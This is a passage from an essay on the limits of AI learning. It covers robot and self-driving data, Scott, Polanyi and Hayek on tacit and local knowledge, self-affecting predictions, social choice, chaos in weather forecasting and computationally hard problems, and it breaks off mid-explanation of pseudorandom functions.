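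Simulation can provide some of the missing data. It works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but poorly for robots that handle objects. Grip depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact points of contact, which are hard to measure and even harder to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a simulation that looks perfect can still teach the wrong movement.

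Video shows real objects being handled, but not the forces or motor commands involved. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people cooking, folding and stacking. Software can track a hand approximately, but it can't yet recover the fingers' three-dimensional motion precisely enough to train robots. Davidson's 1,000 workers with head cameras would record about 300 years of work in four months, but their video would have the same problem.

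Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he cofounded, sells machines that sort parcels. Over four years, they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per parcel. The company used the data to improve the sorting and to teach its robots a different skill, stacking parcels. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 12 hours a day would collect 100,000 years of data in two years.

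However, customers won't buy 100,000 robots until the robots are useful. Goldberg would solve this by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric calculations of how an arm should move, so that a robot is reliable enough to sell before it has much data. The data also needs to be varied, since a robot that handles a hundred million parcels learns a lot about parcels but probably little about dressing a patient. A company would have to expand one task at a time, because the robot must become useful at one job before it can learn from the next.

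### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have been through more of this process than any other robot. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use them to argue that learning in the real world is slow. As Transformer summarises their case, self-driving cars improve through repeated rounds of practice, as AlphaZero did, but have taken decades instead of hours because safety limits the speed of each round. A car company has to test each new version cautiously before installing it in many cars, while AlphaZero could lose thousands of games without hurting anyone.

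Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much driving a direct test of safety would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car with the same rate drove n miles, its chance of causing no deaths would be about

e^(−1.09n / 100,000,000)

A company would need to drive its self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. A larger fleet would take less time but would expose more people to software of unknown safety. Strictly speaking, each major change to the software would also require a new test.

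Waymo, Google's sister company, has worked under these limits. Google began the project in 2009, but the cars did not complete their first million miles with no one at the wheel until early 2023. *The Waymo World Model* (February 2026) reports nearly 200 million such miles, so almost all of Waymo's driverless experience came in about three years. Safety severely slowed the early rounds, but once the cars were good enough to drive themselves, Waymo could collect more data by adding cars.

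Even 200 million miles, spread over many versions of the software, falls short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo can use injury crashes as an early marker instead, because they are much more common than fatal ones. By its own count, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. This is good evidence that the cars are safer overall, though it can't rule out a rare fault that causes only fatal crashes.

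Waymo also reports billions of miles in simulation, at least ten times as many as on real roads. Its newest simulator, based on Google DeepMind's interactive world generator Genie 3, produces what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect. Engineers can use it to rehearse events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Simulation turns some serial experience into parallel experience, since a thousand simulated cars can meet the same hazard at once. But someone has to think of an event before simulating it, and if the big world hypothesis is right, the world will always contain situations that the simulator's makers left out.

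A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 was one such situation. Waymo's software already treated a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic. A simulation of one car at one dead light would not have revealed the problem, because it arose only when hundreds of cars needed help at the same time. Waymo then began updating the software across its whole fleet, so cars in other cities could benefit from what happened in San Francisco.

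## Knowledge that is unwritten, scattered or not yet in existence

Waymo could correct its software because the blocked streets in San Francisco left a record for its engineers to study. Some writers argue that much useful knowledge leaves no such record, or leaves one that outsiders could not use properly. Their main texts are about governments, crafts and markets, and most predate modern AI.

### Scientific forestry

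In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott set out to explain why ambitious government schemes so often fail. His model case is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony invented in the late eighteenth century. Villagers took firewood, fodder, mushrooms and medicines from the forest, but the state's foresters measured timber because that was where the state earned its money.

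To survey a plot, a forester's assistants walked through it side by side with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They hammered the matching nail into every tree they passed. Because each assistant had started with a known number of nails, the forester could count the leftovers to find how many trees of each size the plot contained. The forester then used tables to convert the sizes into volumes of wood.

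The foresters later replanted whole forests to suit the tables. They planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in rows and cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood. The new forests were easy to count, and the first crop grew well, partly because it lived on soil the old forest had built up. A crop takes about 80 years to mature, so the damage became clear only with the second one, when yields fell by 20 to 30 percent, according to an estimate Scott quotes. The undergrowth and dead wood had sheltered the insects, birds and fungi that kept the soil fertile and the pests under control.

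Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical local skill that such schemes ignore. In the Malaysian village where he once lived, red ants were ruining the fruit of a mango tree. An elder, Mat Isa, knew that small black ants would attack the red ones and leave the mangoes alone. He also knew that black ants lay their eggs in the curled dead leaves of the nipah palm. He put out some of these leaves, waited until the eggs were about to hatch, and leaned the leaves against the tree.

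*High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on the book, describes Scott's target as the combination of grand planning with the coercive power of the state. In Scott's account, the worst disasters happened when people were too weak to resist the plan. He does not conclude that science is useless.

### Tacit and local knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, tried to explain why skills like Mat Isa's are hard to pass on. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". In one experiment he describes, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon braced themselves at those syllables but could not say which ones they were. Polanyi thought that people attend *from* such details *to* what they reveal. For example, a blind person with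 a stick notices the kerb rather than the pressure of the handle on their palm.

Friedrich Hayek was more interested in where knowledge is than in whether people can express it. He wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) in answer to economists who believed that a planning board could run an economy. He pointed out that much valuable knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to leave half empty. A planning board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, although these differences may determine what somebody should do.

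Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing that the mine has closed.

People often cite Scott, Polanyi and Hayek together, as if they had made one argument. At least four different claims are involved:

- Nobody has recorded the knowledge.
- The people who have it can't put it into words.
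- It doesn't exist until people choose, trade or compete.
- It changes once people respond to a prediction.

Each would put a different obstacle in the way of an AI system, and the evidence for them differs.

### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

The statistician Cosma Shalizi considers language models a mechanical way of using tradition. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), he argues that they give access to the formulas people have built up over centuries, but only to those available online. This puts small or unwritten languages, secretive crafts and genuinely new ideas at a disadvantage.

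This is true of a model that learns only from the human record, but people can always add to that record. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no online presence. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. According to Google's technical report, the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

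The linguist Eline Visser first had to learn Kalamang from its speakers and write the grammar. The difficulty with unrecorded knowledge is therefore usually the work of recording it, with two exceptions. Nobody can record a skill after the last person who has it dies. And the knowledge of Hayek's shipper is useful only until the steamer leaves, and he has good reason to keep it from anyone who might compete for the cargo.

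### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

The economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to an old problem in automation. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he explained that a programmer cannot write instructions for a task that people do without knowing how they do it. Computers therefore took over bookkeeping long before they could recognise a chair.

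Machine learning avoids the problem because nobody has to state the rules, and skills that people can't describe may still be easy to learn from examples. Speakers of English say "a lovely little old house", not "an old little lovely house", though few could explain why, and language models get the order right from examples. Neural networks learned to recognise speech without being told how people do it. AlphaGo Zero learned to judge Go positions that professionals assess partly by feel. Polanyi wrote that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill, and Waymo's cars now drive without anyone at the wheel.

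Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* accepts the example of driving but considers it a special case, because a driver mostly has to see things and move in response. The essay contrasts driving with the work of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when she meets a local business owner about extending a loan. She notices his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time, all in a single impression. She has also lived in the community for years and has her own reputation at stake. The essay argues that she is interpreting what she sees, and that more processing power would not help a machine do the same.

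The example assumes that her impression is right. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgments with predictions made by a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in at most 16 percent of the studies. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is reliable only when the situation is regular enough to predict and the expert has had feedback to learn from.

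If they are right, a manager who really can detect bad loans must have learned from both cues and outcomes. A machine could learn from the same cues and outcomes, though it might need far more cases. Her years in the community still give her an advantage, because she may know things about the borrower that no recording of the meeting would contain. This advantage depends on what people have recorded, not on whether she can put her knowledge into words.

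### The customer-support study

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (working paper 2023, journal version 2025), examines what happens when a company tries to pass on this kind of skill. It covers 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat for a business software company. The company gave them an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents were free to ignore.

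The assistant had learned from earlier conversations, along with data on how each had turned out and whether the agent was one of the company's best, so nobody had to ask the best agents what they did differently. The company introduced the assistant gradually, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet.

Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The working paper put the gain at 34 percent for new and less skilled agents. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. The weaker agents' messages also became more like those of the stronger agents. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it remained more productive than they were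 before they had it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

This is good evidence that a model can extract skills from examples and pass them on. It is weaker evidence about the bank manager, because in a text chat almost everything the agent and customer exchange appears on the screen. The assistant also helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had little experience of but which still had enough examples in the training data. The study measured how far ordinary agents caught up with the best, so it doesn't show whether a model could find better methods than the best agents use.

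### Knowledge that comes from choosing and trading

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek went further than he had in 1945. He argued that nobody would hold a race or an examination if they knew the result beforehand, and that economic competition is likewise useful because it reveals which goods are worth making and who can make them cheaply. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as using it, so a computer that could process every existing fact would address only half of his argument. Reed relies on this idea when he says that simulated customers can't replace real ones.

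The Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman. Sony surveyed consumers and found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979. The essay argues that no data on what consumers said they wanted could have led to the Walkman, since people came to want one partly because it existed.

However, Morita did have evidence. He had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. This was enough for a good guess, and an AI system could in principle have made the same one from the same behaviour. Neither could have known the guess was right before people started buying.

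Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how much of a product's success is determined in advance. In a 2006 experiment, 14,341 people visited a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Some chose songs without seeing what others had chosen. The rest were randomly assigned to eight separate groups and could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

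The eight groups produced different hits, so success did not depend only on the songs and the listeners' tastes. One song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. Before the experiment began, even someone who knew everything about the songs and the listeners' separate tastes could not have predicted which middling song would win in which group, because early downloads, which were partly a matter of chance, helped decide the outcome.

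This kind of ignorance affects people as much as machines, and both can reduce it by acting. An AI system could release a song or a product, watch the first week's sales and adjust. It would then be taking part in Hayek's discovery procedure, perhaps faster than its competitors, but it could not learn the results inside a data centre before entering the market.

The economist Israel Kirzner argued that people also need the alertness to act on what they know. In his story, which the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother pays five dollars for a toy that calms her baby, then realizes it is just a clear container of marbles. She had marbles and a container at home but had never thought to combine them. The Institute doubts that anyone could program this alertness, but AI is good at long searches through known facts for useful combinations. For example, Claude's agents noticed a repeating pattern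 in DNA that other people had collected.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The American economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known version of the fourth claim in 1976. Governments had chosen new policies using estimates of how the economy behaved under old ones. Lucas objected that people would change their behaviour when the policy changed, and the estimates would then be wrong.

Suppose unemployment, u, depends on inflation, π, and on the inflation people expect, πᵉ, with all three in percent:

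u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

In a country where people expect 2 percent inflation, unemployment is 5 percent in years when inflation is 2 percent, and 3 percent in years when inflation is 6 percent. A model trained on those years would predict that holding inflation at 6 percent would keep unemployment at 3 percent. If the government acted on that prediction, people would come to expect 6 percent inflation and unemployment would return to 5 percent, leaving the country with higher inflation and the same unemployment as before. More data from the earlier years would only make the model more confident in its wrong prediction.

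Lucas's remedy was to model how people form expectations and make decisions, since these may stay the same when policy changes. So his critique applies to patterns that change with policy, and does not show that nobody can predict an economy.

A correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it. Suppose a traffic app predicts a delay of p minutes on a road, some drivers avoid the road as a result, and the actual delay is 30 − 0.5p. If the app predicts 30 minutes, the delay is 15. If it then predicts 15, the delay is 22.5. By using each result as its next prediction, the app approaches 20 minutes, which is correct because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that such a prediction always exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and people's reactions don't jump as the prediction changes.

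The correct prediction can be harder to find if drivers react more strongly. If the delay is 44 − 1.2p, a prediction of 20 minutes is still correct, but an app that starts at 22 and keeps updating to the latest delay will predict 17.6, then 22.9, then 16.5, moving further from 20 each time. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave general conditions under which a model settles when its developers keep retraining it on data it has influenced. In this simple case, the delay has to change by less than a minute for each minute added to the prediction. An app that had learned how drivers react could instead calculate the correct prediction directly.

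None of this helps when someone wants to prove the prediction wrong. If a person orders coffee whenever they are told they will order tea, and tea whenever they are told they will order coffee, no prediction announced to them can be correct. The predictor can keep the prediction secret, but a trader or a general has to act on it to benefit, and the action may reveal it. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who chooses at random leaves no pattern, so even a perfect learner will win only a third of the rounds on average. Less careful opponents leave patterns that an AI system could exploit until the opponents noticed.

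### Whether AI weakens Hayek's case

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI removes two of the main reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. AI can turn local knowledge into data that a company can send to headquarters, and it lets headquarters process far more data at once.

Their model can describe a chain of cafés, each of which is useful only to someone who knows the neighbourhood. If that knowledge can't leave the local manager's head, the chain does best when she owns the café, because she then gains more from learning what her customers like. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the answer depends on how much the cafés benefit from coordination. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of K, central ownership is better whenever

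λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies what an extra unit of effort produces, and α is the share of that unit's uncoordinated value that a café manager could get on her own. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to be about 6 if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it keep track of all 100.

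Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. Independent shops' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007.

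These examples show that computers can centralise some decisions, but selling biscuits is an easy case. The system had records of what had sold and when, and both sides agreed on what success meant. The model assumes that AI can make local knowledge transferable, so it can't be evidence that AI will. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people still have an advantage with rare cases, physical skills and reading faces, but they expect this advantage to shrink.

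Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, replies that Hayek's objection was about more than computing power. People may not tell a planner the truth, they may game whatever it measures, and nobody has risked money at a simulated price. The Cosmos Institute adds that a planner that replaced the market would end the trading it had learned from. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to abolish markets, but it matters less for a large company that still has competitors and customers, the case the model describes best.

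Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI can transfer tacit knowledge but points out that it could transfer it from headquarters to local owners. A café chain's headquarters, for example, has hard-won skills in marketing and supply. If AI gave a local owner those skills, she might no longer need the chain.

Who owns the cafés matters little to what AI can learn. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to "the man on the spot", but his reasons would apply just as well to a machine there. A copy of a model in every café could learn what the neighbourhood likes without sending anything to headquarters. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* similarly argues for many different models that learn alongside people in each workplace. The company says that chess and mathematics suit self-improving AI because their goals are fixed and they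 contain no hidden knowledge, unlike the work of a chef or a shopkeeper. It has a commercial interest in the argument because it builds tools for customising models.

### Forms, cameras and sensors

The foresters' nails recorded one of five sizes for each tree and nothing else. A modern survey could combine satellite images, laser scans, sound recordings and the DNA of fungi in the soil. So it is unclear whether the states in Scott's book failed because some things can't be known from outside or because they collected so few kinds of data.

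*Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), an essay that applies Scott's ideas to computing, argues that better instruments are unlikely to solve the problem. AI tools still sort a messy world into categories, so they can turn raw data into only "a semblance of legibility". The Cosmos Institute makes a similar objection about recordings. Someone has to decide to keep the transcript of a meeting and not the handshake, so the data already reflect a human judgment about what matters.

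No recording is complete, but a recording can contain much more than its makers meant to capture. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors take to look for disease. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which 97 percent of the time. Eye specialists had not known that the difference was visible. This information would have been lost if doctors had only noted signs of disease on a form.

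Hayek's argument about statistics weakens for the same reason. A planner in 1945 had to lump goods together because no office could handle each one separately, but a system that can read the location, condition and history of every item doesn't need to.

Better sensors would have been of limited help to the foresters. Even a perfect recording of the old forest would not have shown what would happen without its undergrowth, because nobody had yet removed it. They could have found out by clearing some plots and leaving others alone, but the decline appeared only in the second crop, so they would still have had to wait about a century. They failed both because of the narrow form and because they changed whole forests before seeing the results of changing a few.

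### Remaking the world to suit the observer

The foresters also made their tables more accurate by planting forests that fitted them. Autor describes the same method in modern automation and calls it environmental control. Engineers who can't build a robot that works in an ordinary warehouse can redesign the warehouse, so that robots carry whole shelves along marked routes and people pick out the goods. This change makes the domain legible, though the robot may be no more capable than before.

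Making the world simpler for machines is often worthwhile. Barcodes, shipping containers and paved roads all did this, and few people would want to give them up. But people also change things without being told to, to suit the algorithms that observe them. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* mentions restaurants that call themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to please mapping apps, and songwriters who move the chorus towards the beginning to please Spotify's algorithms. A model that learned from these restaurants and songs would partly be learning the effects of earlier algorithms.

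An AI system that gathers its own data could do this without anyone intending it. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company, 800 with common problems and 200 with unusual ones. Its AI assistant solves 80 percent of the common problems and 20 percent of the unusual ones, so it helps 680 people. The company then replaces the open text box with a menu of common problems. The assistant now solves 90 percent of these, but the 200 customers with unusual problems can't find them on the menu and give up. The company's recorded success rate rises from 68 to 90 percent, but the assistant helps 72 percent of the original 1,000 customers, and none of those with unusual problems.

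The new arrangement is still slightly better on average, as the first spruce crop was. The danger is that a model trained on the company's records will never learn to solve unusual problems, because the company no longer collects examples of them. The company could avoid this by letting a random 5 percent of customers describe their problems freely. This would lower its score, but the company would find out what the menu leaves out.

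### Work without an agreed score

A learner can have all the data it needs about what people want and still have no consistent majority ranking to aim for. Suppose a town is split into three equal groups over how to use an empty site. The first group's order of preference is park, housing, car park. The second's is housing, car park, park. The third's is car park, park, housing. Two-thirds of the town then prefers the park to housing, two-thirds housing to the car park, and two-thirds the car park to the park.

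Even an AI system that knew everyone's preferences perfectly might not find an option that the majority wants, because one may not exist. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid giving one person all the power. A planner could avoid Arrow's result by measuring how strongly people feel, but people would then have to agree on how to weigh one person's disappointment against another's.

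Hayek made the related point in his 1968 lecture that a market can't be scored by a single total, because it serves millions of people with conflicting goals. A company, by contrast, can rank its goals and judge its decisions by them.

Much of public policy is nevertheless legible. A good trial can show whether a reading programme helps children read. AI may also help people find something they can agree on. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had a language model write statements intended to express the common ground of small groups discussing divisive political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The model could learn from the groups' approval, but a statement that most people can accept may still recommend a bad policy.

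Art has a similar problem, because the score depends on who is judging. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed ordinary readers poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model. The readers identified the source correctly only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and another group rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand. A model could learn to please these readers or specialists in poetry, but it could not learn from any number of ratings which group it should please.

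Taste also changes, sometimes because of the work that people are judging. In 1863, the jury of the Paris Salon, the most important art exhibition in France, rejected Édouard Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, which is now among the most admired paintings of its century. A model trained on the jury's decisions would probably have rejected it too. Predicting the painting's later reputation would have required predicting how painters and the public would respond to Manet over several decades.

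## What chaos and computational hardness put out of reach

Manet's reputation depended on how other people responded to his work. But some things are hard to predict even when nobody's taste matters and scientists know all the laws. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Other problems are computationally hard, which means the answer follows from facts the learner already has, but working it out would take more computing than is feasible.

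### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecast begins with an error δ that grows at a rate λ, the error after a time t is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

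Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and an error of 3.2 degrees makes the forecast useless. Thermometers accurate to 0.1 degrees give a horizon of 10 days, because 0.1 has to double five times to reach 3.2. Thermometers 1,000 times more accurate add about ten doublings, or 20 days. Another 20 days would require thermometers a million times more accurate than the first ones. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes from these logarithmic returns that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict.

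According to this formula, a forecast can reach any horizon if the measurements are precise enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasts of the atmosphere may have a fixed limit, however precise the measurements. His more famous equations of 1963 can't address the question, according to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, because they leave out how motions of different sizes affect one another. In the 1969 model, errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, then spread to those systems. Better instruments confine the error to smaller eddies, but it grows even faster there.

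Suppose errors take 5 days to spread from weather patterns 1,000 kilometres across to patterns twice that size. Suppose also that each halving of the size cuts the time to 63 percent, as in a standard theory of turbulence. Errors that start in the tiniest eddies then reach the largest patterns after

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 13.5 days

A forecaster who measured everything down to about 2 kilometres would already have 13.4 of those days. Perfect instruments would add only three hours.

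Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. Palmer, Döring and Seregin, in *The real butterfly effect* (2014), report evidence for it from weather simulations and forecasts, but say the effect comes and goes in the real atmosphere. The name is slightly misleading. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* argues that a real butterfly can't cause a distant tornado, because friction between molecules would damp out such a small disturbance.

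### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives a case simple enough to calculate. Three round discs, each with radius R = 2 cm, stand in a triangle at least L = 5 cm apart. The player launches a ball and tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

A round disc spreads out the paths of balls much as a curved mirror spreads out light. Suppose two balls arrive on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the disc at slightly different points, where the directions its surface faces differ by an angle of at least d/R. Because each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, their new paths differ by twice that angle, or at least 2d/R. By the time they reach the next disc, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is five times d.

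Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Aiming more precisely than an atom's width doesn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would then make the ball's velocity less certain. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's essay, contrasts pinball with tic-tac-toe, which most people already play perfectly, and with chess, where machines have greatly improved on human play.

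### AI weather forecasting

AI weather models show how much a system can learn about a chaotic world from records alone. Models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather train on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They learn to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and make longer forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models have outperformed the best physics-based models on forecasts of up to ten days, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

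This success was unexpected. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting the weather from data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. The estimate was for a method that searches the past for a day almost identical to today and predicts whatever happened next. Neural networks learn a general rule for how the weather changes, and they can apply what happened in one region to a similar situation in another. The estimate was too high by more than 28 orders of magnitude, largely because it was based on a poor way of learning. Other claims that a domain needs impossible amounts of data may be wrong for the same reason.

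Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They made forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, a year GraphCast had not trained on, and compared each with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the network repeatedly to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have reduced the error. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error on average, and all 732 improved. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

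Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses data on how the weather turned out. The experiment shows that some starting conditions lead GraphCast close to the real weather a month later, but not that any instrument could measure them in advance. Some of the adjustments to the starting conditions also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse.

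Vonich and Hakim acknowledge these limits but argue that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should have matched the real weather for so long. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig found that AI weather models don't reproduce the growth of small errors. They had found the same fault in Pangu-Weather in 2023, and this time they tested six AI models against a conventional physics-based one. They reduced the uncertainty in the starting conditions to as little as a thousandth of its present level. In the physics-based model, tiny errors grew quickly around storms and then spread. However precise the starting conditions were, its forecasts reached Selz and Craig's chosen error limit within 12 or 13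 days.

Some of the AI models showed no such limit. Each improvement in precision gave them the same amount of extra time, as in the formula for T. Others seemed to have a limit, but it came from numerical noise, much of it produced by the graphics chips they ran on. In two models, the noise disappeared when the researchers used ordinary processors.

A model in which small errors hardly grow is poor evidence that such errors hardly matter in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim can reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of GraphCast. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based model more on this question, although they used a single starting date and treated a conventional model as the standard. It could therefore be possible to predict large weather patterns more than two weeks ahead, but nobody has yet made a month-long forecast of this kind without already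 knowing the outcome.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the AI models' accuracy and their lack of a butterfly effect have the same cause. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so a model learns how these motions affect large weather patterns on average, but not how errors in the motions grow. They tested this with the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead at each step. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small errors did not grow quickly in it. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

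Part of that loss may arise simply because the 1-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often and can add an error each time. But the researchers found the same trade-off in a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest intervals behaved more like the true system, but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. More complete data can therefore make a learner worse at predicting what people care about.

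Leaving out detail also has drawbacks. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do, and suspect that the missing small scales may be part of the reason. Newer AI models, which generate a range of possible forecasts, haven't solved the problem. Chen and colleagues tested four and found that they reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale errors poorly. Three also failed to reproduce the expected transfer of energy from smaller motions to larger ones.

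Forecasts of averages can reach much further ahead. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, reports that its 2013 system could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of tropical rain that moves around the globe, about 27 days ahead. The system could also predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. They make an exception for systems whose statistics change unpredictably.

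### Systems with no shortcut

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows the starting state exactly. Finzi and colleagues tested what language models can learn using cellular automata, which update a row of 0s and 1s by a fixed rule. Some of these automata are easy to predict, and others seem hard. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. This rule has a shortcut. After 8 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 8 places away was 1 at the start, and the same holds for every other power of two. A program can combine seven such jumps to move the row forward a million steps.

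Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for Rule 30, whose output looked random to the language models. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states with much less work than running every step. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that such systems are common in nature. This remains a conjecture, and even Rule 30 has not been proven irreducible. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the nth cell in the central column of Rule 30's pattern always takes at least about n units of work.

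An AI system could still simulate an irreducible process step by step, and a fast computer can stay well ahead of a slow process. But some processes, such as the reaction of chemicals in a beaker, happen faster than any computer can simulate them. The quickest way to learn the result may then be to mix the chemicals and see. Even so, an irreducible process can have predictable averages. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

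### Functions that no efficient learner can predict

Cryptographers can build functions that are unlearnable in practice, if a standard assumption holds. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986).

The construction starts with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a secret string of random digits into one twice as long. No efficient test can distinguish its output from truly random digits. To compute the function for an input such as 0110, a program applies the generator to a secret key. It keeps the left half of the result if the first digit of the input is 0, and the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, uses the second digit to choose again, and continues through the remaining digits.

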